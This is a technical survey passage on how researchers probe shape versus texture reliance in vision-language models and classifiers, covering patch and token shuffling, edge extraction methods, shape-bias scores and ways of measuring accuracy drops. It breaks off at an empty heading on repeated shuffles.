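The baseline retained 71% of its accuracy on shuffled pictures, and the network trained with the event-camera teacher retained 53%. Kihara and colleagues interpret the larger drop as support for their claim that the teacher made the network depend more on shape. Zhang and Zhu reasoned similarly about adversarial training.

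The seams between shuffled patches could also explain the result, because they break edges. In the same study, the network with the event-camera teacher also did worse than the baseline under heavy pixelation, which breaks up edges but leaves the parts of an object in place. A network that depends on unbroken edges would do badly on shuffled pictures even if it ignored how the parts were arranged. It would still be using shape, in the form of contours, but perhaps only local shape.

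Rotating the patches hurt both networks more than shuffling them did, by about 7 points for the baseline and 6 for the other. Because rotation preserves the overall layout better, the networks probably did not depend mainly on layout and had instead learned parts and textures in their usual orientation. Patch rotation is therefore not a cleaner way to remove global shape, because it disturbs local cues that shuffling leaves alone. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much the orientation of small parts matters.

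### Shuffling image tokens instead of the picture

In a VLM that generates text, a researcher can also shuffle the image tokens between the visual encoder and the language model. The encoder then processes an intact image, and only the order of its outputs changes. This tests a different part of the system than shuffling patches in the image itself.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly reordered the image tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 after they had passed through the encoder and the projection. They compared the model's accuracy with the shuffled tokens to its usual score on four sets of questions. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and POPE contains questions about whether a given object is present. GQA is one of the two question sets that Usama and colleagues used to test corruptions. CV-Bench 2D includes questions about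 where objects are relative to one another.

| Questions | Usual order (%) | Shuffled tokens (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.36 | 58.62 | 2.74 |
| VQAv2 | 78.20 | 77.35 | 0.85 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59 | 56.26 | 0.33 |
| POPE | 87.30 | 87.10 | 0.20 |

Qi and colleagues call this a "bag-of-tokens" tendency, by analogy with bag-of-words language models, which ignore word order. They also averaged tokens together to reduce their number, retraining the model each time. Going from 576 tokens to one lowered accuracy by at most 8.5% on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D. A single token has no order, so the language model evidently didn't need token order to answer most of these questions.

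How much patch shuffling reveals depends on the questions. Whether a picture contains a cat doesn't depend on where the cat is, so even a model with an excellent grasp of layout should show only a tiny drop on POPE. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks may not test spatial detail effectively, so they made their own, with simple coloured shapes at random positions. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 was right 79.6% of the time on questions such as which colour is at the bottom of the picture, but only 37.0% of the time on questions about the relative positions of colours. The model is clearly weak on spatial relations, but it could not have done so well on the first kind of question without some information about position.

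Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the size of LLaVA's image tokens. As vectors, these are typically ten to a hundred times longer than its word tokens, which they argue obscures the signal for a token's position in the sequence. When they scaled the image tokens down and retrained the model, its score on CV-Bench 2D rose from 56.59% to 59.91%. The gain fits their explanation, but the mechanism is probably less direct than their derivation implies, because LLaVA's language model already rescales each token before it computes attention.

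An earlier experiment found a similar indifference to order inside the language model. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for the individual units that contributed most to each noun in a caption, such as "church". They shuffled the image tokens, repeated the search, and computed the share of the top $k$ units that stayed the same:

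$$r_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{|S_k|}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of top units before the shuffle and $S'_k$ is the set after it. Over 1,000 pictures, shuffling had little effect on which units ranked highest in either LLaVA or InstructBLIP. But Pan and colleagues averaged only over nouns that appeared in both captions, so the average excludes any object that the model stopped mentioning after the shuffle. InstructBLIP is also an unusual case because its tokens come from the Q-Former's queries, so reordering them doesn't rearrange regions of the picture.

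Even for LLaVA, whose tokens correspond to places in the image, a small drop in performance after the tokens are shuffled does not show that the model is insensitive to arrangement. By the time a token leaves the encoder, it may carry both its original position and some context from its surroundings, so the model may still be able to recover the original layout. When a researcher shuffles the image patches before encoding instead, the encoder assigns each patch its new position, and the tokens describe the shuffled layout.

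### How VLMs bind objects to places

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models use the positions carried within the tokens. Spatial variable binding means connecting an object to its properties and its place, for example registering that the square on the left is red. They tested two sizes of Qwen2-VL, along with Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4b and Pixtral-12B.

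Most of Cui and colleagues' pictures show three objects in a row or a column. They trained a linear probe on the tokens of the three objects, taken just after the projection, to predict which object came first, second or third. The probe was almost always right on new pictures. When they applied it to the background tokens, which it hadn't been trained on, it sorted these into strips. In a picture with objects in a row, it also labelled the empty background above and below the left-hand object "left". So information about the layout was present before the language model processed the tokens, and it had spread well beyond the objects.

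Cui and colleagues then changed this information to see whether the model's answer changed. Suppose a picture shows a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right, and the question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. They replaced the tokens for the left-hand strip with tokens from the right-hand strip of a second picture, which also contained a red square. Likewise, they replaced the tokens for the right-hand strip with tokens from a left-hand strip that contained a blue square. The red square was still on the left in the token order, but its tokens now came from the right-hand side of a picture.

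Qwen2-VL-7B switched its answer from "red" to "blue", though it would still have answered "red" if its language model had relied on the order of the tokens. Replacing only the tokens of the squares, and not those of the surrounding background, didn't reliably change the answer. The other models mostly behaved similarly, but Gemma's answers didn't follow the swap when the objects were in a column.

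This is close to a direct test of the question the token shuffle leaves open, because the order of the tokens and their contents indicate different answers. For horizontal arrangements, four of the five models answered according to the contents. Randomly shuffling the tokens destroys their order but doesn't change their contents, so these models could still answer spatial questions correctly after a shuffle. "Bag of tokens" may then fairly describe how little the language model needs the order, but that doesn't mean the model has lost the information about where things are.

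The order of the tokens also helps. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that appeared alone in the centre of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with those of an empty picture. That removed the encoder's information about the layout and left only the token order. Accuracy on coloured squares fell from 100% to 60% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% for Gemma, where guessing would give 33%. Further swaps showed that the language model had begun to compute the order in its middle layers. It seems to have a weaker mechanism of its own, which becomes important when the encoder's information is missing.

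Results on real photographs were similar. Cui and colleagues took questions that a model had got wrong about which of two objects was to the left of or above the other. They then strengthened, in every image token, the directions that their probes had found, choosing the strength on one set of failures and testing it on another. This corrected 18 of 52 held-out failures for Qwen2-VL-2B and 15 of 62 for Gemma, compared with 9 and 7 when they strengthened random directions. Although the samples are small, the results suggest that at least some spatial errors occur because the encoder's signal is present but too weak.

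How early that signal appears depends on the encoder's design. Gemma's encoder adds learned position vectors at the input, where a probe could recover the order of the objects with 100% accuracy before any self-attention. Qwen2-VL supplies position only within self-attention, so probing did no better than guessing at the input but reached 100% accuracy by the tenth layer. LLaVA-1.5 wasn't among the five models, but its CLIP encoder adds learned position vectors as Gemma's does, so its tokens very probably carry their positions too.

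Pixtral was the exception. Swapping strips of its encoded tokens had no effect until the middle layers of the language model, which apparently derived the order from the sequence. It was also by far the weakest of the five on the simple pictures, scoring 55% on coloured squares. If this account is right, shuffling image tokens should harm Pixtral's answers to spatial questions more than Qwen2-VL's. Qwen3-VL would need a modified test because it also feeds features from inside the encoder into the first layers of the language model, and shuffling only the projected tokens would leave those features in their original order.

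## Edge extraction

Edge extraction is meant to keep contours in place and discard surfaces, the reverse of patch shuffling. A program finds the places where brightness changes sharply and draws a thin line at each, usually white on black. What counts as a sharp change depends on the program and its settings, so the same photograph can produce quite different edge maps.

### The Canny method

The best-known method comes from Canny's *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection* (1986). He wanted a detector to mark real edges and nothing else, place its marks close to the true edge, and respond only once to each edge. *Canny Edge Detector*, a tutorial for the widely used image-processing library OpenCV, describes the usual version in four steps: smoothing the image, computing its gradient, thinning the edges and applying two thresholds.

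The program first converts the picture to greyscale and smooths it slightly, so that a single noisy pixel doesn't register as an edge. It then measures how fast brightness changes around each pixel, using two 3×3 grids of weights known as Sobel kernels:

$$K_x = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & +1 \\ -2 & 0 & +2 \\ -1 & 0 & +1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad K_y = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ +1 & +2 & +1 \end{bmatrix}$$

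Suppose a dark cat sits to the left of a pale wall, and the three columns of pixels around their border have brightness 50, 50 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying each pixel by its weight in $K_x$ and adding up the rows gives the horizontal response:

$$G_x = (200 - 50) + 2(200 - 50) + (200 - 50) = 600$$

The vertical response $G_y$ is 0 because the top and bottom rows are the same. The edge strength is $G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2} = 600$, and the gradient is horizontal, so the border runs vertically. For any three uniform columns, the response is four times the difference between the outer two, so the maximum is 1,020.

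That calculation left out the smoothing. If the program first replaces each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, as OpenCV's example does, the border becomes a ramp of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The responses are then 200, 400, 400 and 200, which would make a thick line. Thinning keeps a pixel only if its response is the largest along the gradient direction, with a rule for ties, so the border shrinks to a line one pixel wide.

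The program then applies two thresholds. It accepts every pixel above the upper threshold, rejects every pixel below the lower one, and accepts a pixel in between only if it connects to one above the upper threshold. Canny recommended an upper threshold two to three times the lower. In OpenCV's example, the lower threshold can go up to 100 and the upper is three times the lower, so it can reach 300. The smoothed border of the cat has a response of 400, so it is accepted even at those maximum settings.

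A whisker is harder to detect. If it is one pixel wide, with brightness 200 against a background of 50, the unsmoothed responses are 600 on either side of it and 0 on the whisker itself, so the map would show two parallel lines for one whisker. After smoothing, the responses on either side fall to 200, between the thresholds, so the whisker appears in the map only if it joins a stronger edge, such as the line of the muzzle.

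More smoothing removes more fur but also damages contours more. Canny proved a version of this trade-off for a filter that detects a step in brightness under random noise. Making the filter $w$ times wider improves its signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{w}$, but its marks land, on average, $\sqrt{w}$ times as far from the true edge. A filter four times as wide therefore doubles both. Fur isn't random noise, but smoothing it away involves much the same trade-off.

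### Learned detectors

Canny's method uses only brightness, so it treats the border of a cat and the border of a stripe alike. In *Richer Convolutional Features for Edge Detection*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict where people would draw boundaries. Their detector, RCF, is built on the image classifier VGG16 and combines features from all thirteen of its convolutional layers. The early layers pick up fine detail, and the later ones respond more strongly to the borders of large objects and parts.

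Their main training material was BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs (300 of them for training and validation) in which four to nine people had traced the boundaries. Let $y$ be the share of those people who marked a given pixel, and $P$ the probability of a boundary that the network predicts there. The training penalty for the pixel is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\alpha \log(1 - P) & \text{if } y = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0 < y \le 0.5 \\ -\beta \log P & \text{if } y > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

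where the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stop the many empty pixels from swamping the few that lie on a boundary. If three of five people marked a pixel, the network learns to draw a line there. If only two did, training ignores the pixel. Hardly anyone traces individual hairs, so $y$ is 0 throughout most of a cat's fur, and the network pays a penalty for every line it draws there. That is why RCF tends to drop texture edges that Canny's method keeps.

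Liu and colleagues scored detectors by the F-measure, which combines the share of drawn lines that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. RCF scored 0.806, or 0.811 when it processed each picture at three sizes. Canny's method scored 0.611 and people scored 0.803. People score below 1 largely because they disagree about what to trace. Canny's low score is partly due to the benchmark's rules, under which a correctly located stripe counts as an error if the annotators left it out.

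RCF produces a greyscale image that is brighter where a boundary is more likely. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) used a four-stage version of RCF. They took the output of the second stage, which they thought showed the essential shapes, and turned every pixel black or white at a threshold of 128. A later stage would have given coarser contours.

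A learned detector such as RCF removes texture more selectively, but its edge maps depend on what it has learned about objects. If RCF misses the outline of an unfamiliar machine, a VLM will fail on that edge map no matter how well it uses shape. If RCF separates a camouflaged moth from the bark, the VLM no longer has to find the moth's outline itself.

### What an edge map removes and adds

Edge extraction removes colour and most shading as well as texture. If the brightness of a ball falls smoothly from 200 to 80 over 100 pixels, the Sobel response is about 10, far below a threshold of 100, so the ball looks flat. The shine and transparency that reveal material are also lost, so a glass, a steel cup and a paper cup of the same shape have nearly the same lines. A black-and-white map also loses contrast, so the line between a black cat and a white wall looks no stronger than the line along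 a crease in a cushion.

Edge maps remove colour, shading and material cues as well as texture, so a drop in performance on them can't be attributed to texture alone. Testing the model on greyscale versions of the pictures can help estimate how much of the drop is due to colour, but there is no similarly simple control for shading or material.

Edge maps also contain lines that don't belong to any object, such as the outline of a cast shadow or of a highlight on a spoon.

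A program that extracts edges from the whole picture traces the background as well as the object. In a picture of a cat on a sofa, the sofa's arms, the cushion seams and a picture frame on the wall all become white lines, and nothing indicates which lines belong to the cat. If the cushions have a coarse weave, they may have more lines than the cat. Background outlines can still provide useful context. For example, the outlines of a plate and a glass make it more likely that the thin object beside them is a fork. Researchers can avoid the clutter by cutting the object out first, but this gives it a complete outline, even where a white cat had blended into a white wall. The complete outline makes the object easier to recognize, but removing the background also removes context, so results on the two kinds of edge map aren't comparable.

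### Unfamiliar pictures

An edge map also looks unlike most photographs a model has seen in training, and this distribution shift alone can lower accuracy. Nearly all of its pixels are black, and it has no intermediate greys. It also differs from most drawings, which have dark lines on a light background. That may matter, because inverting the colours of photographs lowered VLMs' accuracy by about ten points in VLM-RobustBench.

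When Mummadi and colleagues trained a network on photographs and edge maps together, the edge maps made it worse at recognising photographs. They attributed this to the maps' lack of natural image statistics and gave them only a hundredth of the photographs' weight.

Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that a network can fail on strange pictures even when it has the features to recognise them. They took a small network, a ResNet18 trained on photographs, and adjusted only the scale and offset parameters of its normalisation layers, which change how strongly each feature counts, leaving its filters unchanged. On photographs repainted in the style of paintings, its accuracy rose from 42.0% to 68.0%. On blurred photographs, a separate adjustment raised it from 43.0% to 77.3%. The adjustment used examples of the new pictures, so the network learned something from them, but its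 filters evidently already captured much of what it needed. Mummadi and colleagues didn't repeat this with edge maps. If edge maps behave similarly, a model's accuracy could drop sharply on them even though its encoder represents shape quite well.

### Hard cases

An edge map of a zebra can show every stripe but miss parts of the animal's outline. Suppose the dark stripes have brightness 30, the white ones 220, and the dry grass behind the animal 200. The border between two stripes gives a response of 760, while the border between a white stripe and the grass gives only 80, which is below the lower threshold in OpenCV's example. The outline therefore breaks wherever a white stripe meets the grass. Raising the thresholds to remove the stripes would remove the rest of the outline first. RCF may do better, depending on what the annotators traced. Where only a minority of them drew the stripes,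 the training rule ignored those pixels, so the network learned nothing from them.

Edge extraction works almost perfectly on a smooth apple, but the resulting map is nearly useless for identifying the apple. The outline is close to a circle, which also fits an orange, a tomato or a ball. A model that answers "ball" may have used the shape correctly, because the edge map omits the colour and shine that distinguished the apple.

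The apple also shows how little information an edge map gives a Vision Transformer. If the apple is a circle 200 pixels across in the middle of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, it covers 63% of the photograph, but its outline takes up only a little over 1% of the pixels in the edge map. If the encoder divides the edge map into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, the outline passes through 52 of them and the other 144 are completely black. Before self-attention, the tokens for black squares inside the apple differ from those for black squares in the background only in their positions.

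Overlapping objects are also harder to tell apart in an edge map than in a photograph. In a photograph of a cat in front of a sofa, the fur on one side of a border shows that the border belongs to the cat. In the edge map, only the way the lines meet indicates which object is in front. If two tabbies lie together, their coats may be so similar that the border between them is lost, and the map shows a single outline with two heads.

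Finally, thin lines may fade or disappear when the picture is shrunk for the encoder. Suppose a program draws lines one pixel wide on a picture 896 pixels across, and the model shrinks the picture to 224. If shrinking averages each 4×4 block, a vertical line fills one column in four and its brightness falls from 255 to about 64. If shrinking keeps one pixel from each block, the line disappears in three positions out of four. A researcher can avoid this by resizing the photograph before extracting edges, although resizing may blur away details such as whiskers or the tines of a fork. Canny noted that scratches, cracks and printed matter often produce contours only one or two pixels wide, which even his narrowest edge detector couldn't handle well.

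### Other ways to keep shape

A silhouette fills the object with a single colour on a plain background. This removes the original background and every internal contour, so a silhouette tests global shape more strictly than an edge map does. A coat hanger is still easy to recognise as a silhouette, but a cat curled up asleep becomes an oval. To make a silhouette, a person or another program must also decide exactly which pixels belong to the object.

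People who make line drawings leave out details such as shadows and cushion seams, and may exaggerate features such as ears. Wang and colleagues collected ImageNet-Sketch in 2019 to match the size and classes of ImageNet's test photographs, and researchers often use it to test how well classifiers recognize drawings. But its drawings don't show the same objects as the photographs, so the drop in accuracy from photographs to drawings partly reflects differences in pose and difficulty. VLMs trained on pictures from the internet have probably also seen more drawings than Canny edge maps.

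Bilateral filtering is more selective than ordinary blur. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, but gives less weight to neighbours that are far away or differ in brightness. The weight for a difference in brightness of $d$ is commonly

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. If $\sigma$ is 25, a neighbour that differs by 10 levels has a weight of 0.92, while one that differs by 150 has practically none. The filter therefore smooths away faint variations in a cat's fur and leaves its border with a pale wall sharp. A zebra's stripes differ by more than 150 levels, so they stay. How much texture and shape each filter actually removes is something that researchers can measure.

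Edge-enhancing diffusion works more like ink spreading through paper. Brightness and colour spread freely along edges but only slowly across them, according to the equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot (D \, \nabla u)$$

where $u$ is the picture, which starts as the original photograph. The matrix $D$ sets the rate of spreading in each direction. Along an edge the rate is 1, and across it the rate is

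$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + |\nabla u_\sigma|^2 / \kappa^2}}$$

Here $u_\sigma$ is a slightly blurred copy of the picture and $\kappa$ is a contrast setting. Where the gradient is a tenth of $\kappa$, $g$ is 0.995 and the picture smooths almost equally in all directions, but $g$ falls to about 0.1 where the gradient is ten times $\kappa$. After thousands of steps, fur becomes a patch of nearly uniform colour with a clear border.

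A diffused image looks like a simplified painting. It is much closer to a photograph than an edge map is, so distribution shift is probably a smaller problem. However, diffusion keeps colour, so a model that recognises a diffused lemon may be relying on the yellow.

### Separating the cues in 43 models

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each of 1,200 ImageNet photographs from sixteen classes. They made the "shape" version with 16,384 steps of edge-enhancing diffusion and the "texture" version with Voronoi shuffling. Voronoi shuffling picks 32 random points and assigns each pixel to the nearest one, which divides the picture into 32 irregular cells. It then fills each cell with a piece with the same outline from a random place in the original. Unlike patch shuffling, this can repeat some parts of the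 picture and omit others. In a 224-pixel picture, an average cell has the area of a square 40 pixels wide.

They tested 43 classifiers, including twelve VLMs that matched pictures with class names. If $Q_S$ is a model's accuracy on the diffused pictures and $Q_T$ its accuracy on the shuffled ones, its shape bias is

$$S = \frac{Q_S / s}{Q_S / s + Q_T / t}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the average values of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ over all 43 models. Heinert and colleagues call a model shape-biased if $S$ is above 0.5. These are some of the results:

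| Model | Original (%) | Diffused (%) | Voronoi-shuffled (%) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 (convolutional classifier) | 98.9 | 32.6 | 84.8 | 0.363 |
| ViT B16 (transformer classifier) | 99.4 | 69.9 | 93.1 | 0.528 |
| CLIP RN101 (convolutional encoder) | 96.7 | 60.5 | 77.6 | 0.537 |
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 0.611 |
| CLIP ViT-B16 | 97.7 | 83.1 | 88.8 | 0.582 |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 97.6 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 0.572 |
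| SigLIP-base (VLM) | 97.5 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 0.602 |
| FLAVA (VLM) | 95.5 | 75.2 | 60.5 | 0.649 |

All twelve VLMs scored above 0.5, but eight lost more accuracy on the diffused pictures than on the shuffled ones. CLIP ViT-L14 lost 13.1 points when diffusion removed texture and 3.6 when shuffling removed the original arrangement. It still counts as shape-biased because the average model did much worse on diffused pictures (a little under 60%) than on shuffled ones (85.4%). The score therefore measures a model relative to the other 42 and doesn't establish which cue the model uses more. The low average on diffused pictures may mean that most classifiers depend on texture, or that 16,384 steps of diffusion damage a picture more than shuffling 32 cells does.

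CLIP ViT-B16 did better than CLIP ViT-B32 on both kinds of picture but has a lower shape bias. ViT-B16 cuts pictures into 16-pixel squares and ViT-B32 into 32-pixel squares. The shuffled cells are only about 40 pixels wide, so most 32-pixel squares contain a seam, which may be why ViT-B32 does relatively badly on the shuffled pictures. If so, part of its measured shape bias reflects difficulty with seams rather than reliance on shape.

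Heinert and colleagues checked the shape-bias measure on networks trained in extreme ways, and it clearly responded to the large differences in training. A ResNet101 trained on shuffled patches scored 95.1% on the original images but 5.1% on the diffused ones, no better than guessing among sixteen classes. Its shape bias was 0.104, compared with 0.769 for a transformer trained on photographs repainted in the style of paintings.

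It also ranks the models much as the older test of shape bias does, which uses the mixed outline-and-texture pictures from 2019. The rank correlation is 0.905, where 1 would mean the same order. Heinert and colleagues chose Voronoi shuffling after comparing several methods partly by this correlation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. With an 8×8 patch shuffle instead, the correlation was 0.268, and with diamond-shaped patches it was −0.296. Accuracy on the diffused pictures alone gave 0.925, so the shuffled pictures added nothing to the agreement.

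The 8×8 shuffle did so poorly because it separated models by something other than texture. Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, correctly classified 18.6% of the shuffled pictures, while BEiT, a transformer, correctly classified 97.1%. This gap suggests that a shuffle's result depends heavily on how an architecture handles regular cuts.

### Training on edge maps

Edge maps can also be used for training. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs repainted in other styles and found that both shape bias and robustness to corruptions increased. Many researchers concluded that a preference for shape makes a network robust. Mummadi and colleagues tested this conclusion by training on edge maps to increase shape bias.

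Mummadi and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on twenty ImageNet classes with 25,784 training photographs. One network learned first from RCF edge maps and then from edge maps and photographs together. Others learned from repainted photographs, repainted edge maps or mixtures. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The researchers then tested the networks on 100 pictures in which outline and texture matched different classes, and on fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions.

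| Added training pictures | Answers that followed shape (of 100) | Average accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 64.69 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.01 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.81 |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 71.55 |
| Blend of repainted edge maps and photographs | 22 | 78.96 |

Edge maps raised shape bias more than repainted photographs did, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell slightly. The most robust network relied on shape in only 22 cases. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting helps because it gives a network more varied pictures that still resemble photographs, and that the extra shape bias is a by-product.

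They also used a 4×4 patch shuffle to measure shape bias. In a separate comparison, the network trained only on photographs kept 67.2% of its answers correct on shuffled pictures, while the network with edge maps kept 34.1%. Seams between the patches may partly explain the second figure, as they may for the network with the event-camera teacher. The results on pictures with conflicting cues, which don't have these seams, also suggest that the network with edge maps has a stronger shape bias.

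Heinert and colleagues have since found a similar separation between shape bias and robustness in a much wider range of models. FLAVA had the highest shape bias of the 43 but kept only 66.6% of its accuracy under five kinds of image damage, averaged over several strengths. EVA02, a large transformer classifier with a shape bias of 0.581, kept 80.3%. Over all the models, the rank correlation between shape bias and robustness was 0.707. A simpler quantity did better, at 0.951:

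$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2 Q_O}$$

where $Q_O$ is accuracy on the original pictures. $R$ is high when a model can manage with either cue missing, whichever it prefers. Some of that correlation is to be expected, because diffusion resembles blur, and blur was among the five kinds of damage. The pattern also didn't carry over to 23 models that label every pixel of a street or indoor scene. For those, Heinert and colleagues found that shape bias predicted robustness better than $R$ did.

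## Measuring and comparing drops in accuracy

The most direct measure of a transformation's effect is the drop in accuracy from the original pictures to the altered ones, in percentage points. Losing 20 points is much more serious for a model that started at 45% than for one that started at 90%, so researchers also use ratios. The choice of measure can determine which of two models looks more robust.

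### Three measures of the same loss

Let $a_0$ be a model's accuracy on the original pictures, $a$ its accuracy on the transformed ones and $c$ the accuracy it would get by chance. Then

$$\text{drop} = a_0 - a \qquad \text{retained accuracy} = \frac{a}{a_0} \qquad \text{chance-corrected retention} = \frac{a - c}{a_0 - c}$$

Suppose two models name the object in each picture from four options, so chance accuracy $c$ is 25%. They do this first with the intact pictures and then with the same pictures shuffled in a 4×4 grid.

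| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures (%) | 90 | 60 |
| Shuffled pictures (%) | 60 | 40 |
| Drop (points) | 30 | 20 |
| Retained accuracy (%) | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Chance-corrected retention (%) | 53.8 | 42.9 |

Model B is more robust when measured by the drop in accuracy, the two models are equal when measured by the share of accuracy each retains, and model A is more robust when that share is corrected for chance.

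The correction assumes that a model recognises a share $k$ of the objects and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)c$, so $k = (a-c)/(1-c)$. Dividing this by the same expression for the original pictures gives the formula above. Under this assumption, model A recognised 87% of the objects before the shuffle and 47% after it, while model B went from 47% to 20%. Half of model B's correct answers on shuffled pictures were lucky guesses, which retained accuracy includes as if they were recognition.

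Chance-corrected retention is therefore usually the best measure of how much recognition remains, but it becomes unstable when $a_0$ is close to $c$. For a model that scores 35% on four-option questions, an error of 2 points in $a$ changes retention by 20 points. The drop in accuracy is worth reporting as well because calculating it requires no assumption about guessing.

Burgert and colleagues call both ratios "relative accuracy". They use the uncorrected ratio to compare models with people, and the corrected ratio to compare datasets with different numbers of classes.

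### Answer options and image-free baselines

Real models don't guess evenly among the options. A model that can tell only that an edge map shows an animal will name a cat correctly every time if no other option is an animal, but only about a quarter of the time if all of them are. Easy options can therefore hide a loss of 75 points, and correcting for guessing with $c$ = 25% won't recover it. The remedy is to take the wrong options from the same broad category as the correct answer and keep them the same for every version of a picture.

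The wording of a question can also reveal its answer, so a researcher can set $c$ to image-free accuracy, the score on the same questions without pictures, instead of the guessing rate. Chance-corrected retention is then the share of the visual gain, as Saxena and colleagues call it, that remains when the images are altered.

Image-free accuracy can be very high. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models on existing test questions without the pictures and found that models could answer over 70% of those in its "General" category. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) without the picture. That way of counting includes many lucky guesses, since five independent random guessers would produce at least one correct answer on 76% of four-option questions ($1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76$). *DatBench* allows for guessing by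 requiring more models to succeed before it removes a multiple-choice question.

The baseline can also be too low if a model leaves questions blank. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 left 79% of the questions blank when it had no picture and 38% when it had one. Counting those blanks as errors would make the picture look more useful than it was. The paper instead compared only the questions that a model had answered both with and without the picture (805 for GPT-5.5), and it notes that this subset isn't random. For models that expose their probabilities for each option, comparing those probabilities avoids the problem.

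When the task is to name an object and all classes are equally common, accuracy without the image should be close to the guessing rate. A much higher score means that the text contains clues to the answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test for VLMs, also includes a run with the picture and the options but no question. A model can score well on this run even if the test is sound, because the picture and options can make the question fairly obvious, as when the picture shows a bus and the options are four colours.

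### Uninformative test items

If a model would give the same answers to 60% of the questions however the images were altered, a 30-point drop in accuracy on the other 40% lowers overall accuracy by only 12 points. Differences in accuracy between two transformations shrink in the same proportion.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called Bench-C to remove such items. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing sets and applied nineteen ordinary corruptions at five severities to each picture. Three small VLMs answered every version. For each model, question and corruption, Sui and colleagues measured how much the answer varied over the five severities:

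$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of severities at which the model chose option $k$. With four options, $G$ is 0.64 if a model gives one answer at three severities and another at two. If it gives the same answer at all five, $G$ is 0.

All three models varied their answers with severity on only 1,750 questions. On the other 56%, at least one model never did so under any of the nineteen corruptions. From the 1,750, Sui and colleagues chose 849 with high variation and diverse pictures and wording.

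This selection makes the test more sensitive but also inflates the drops, because it keeps only questions where damage had already changed small models' answers. Sui and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as failure rates on ordinary pictures. The same method would be unreliable for comparing cues. If a researcher kept only the questions whose answers changed under a 4×4 shuffle, the shuffle would look more harmful than an edge map partly because of the selection.

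Sui and colleagues tested thirteen larger models on Bench-C. Emu3-Chat fell from 35.2% to 31.1%, the second-smallest drop, and retained 88% of its accuracy. But if guessing scores 25% on these questions, the drop was small largely because the model started only about 10 points above chance, and its chance-corrected retention is about 60%, the lowest of the thirteen.

Accuracy also misses changes in how strongly a model supports its answer. To capture these, Sui and colleagues define a Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) from the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. Let $C$ be the gap between the highest of these probabilities and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Let $S$ be the entropy of the probabilities, scaled so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means that all options are equally likely. With $\Delta$ for the change from the clean picture to the damaged one,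 and $[x]_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The two products are penalties. One applies when the gap grows while the model becomes more certain, and the other when the gap shrinks while the model becomes less certain.

Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.85 on a clean picture of a cat and 0.40 on a damaged one, with the rest spread evenly over three other options. Its answer is right both times, so accuracy doesn't change. But $C$ rises from 0.15 to 0.60, and the RAS is −0.45. If the model had instead given 0.85 to "fox" on the damaged picture, the RAS would have been −0.70.

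The two measures ranked different models first on Bench-C. Falcon2 had the smallest drop in accuracy, at 4.0 points, but mPLUG-Owl3 had the best RAS, at −0.049. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on clean pictures but came last on both measures, with a drop of 11.5 points and a RAS of −0.118.

In a test of cues, option probabilities could show a model's support for "cat" weakening at a 3×3 shuffle, before its answers start to change at 4×4. The RAS is less suitable because it penalizes lower confidence in a correct answer, even though lower confidence may be appropriate when the picture is a bare edge map. Sui and colleagues also caution that the probabilities aren't comparable between model families.

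### Repeated shuffles and paired intervals

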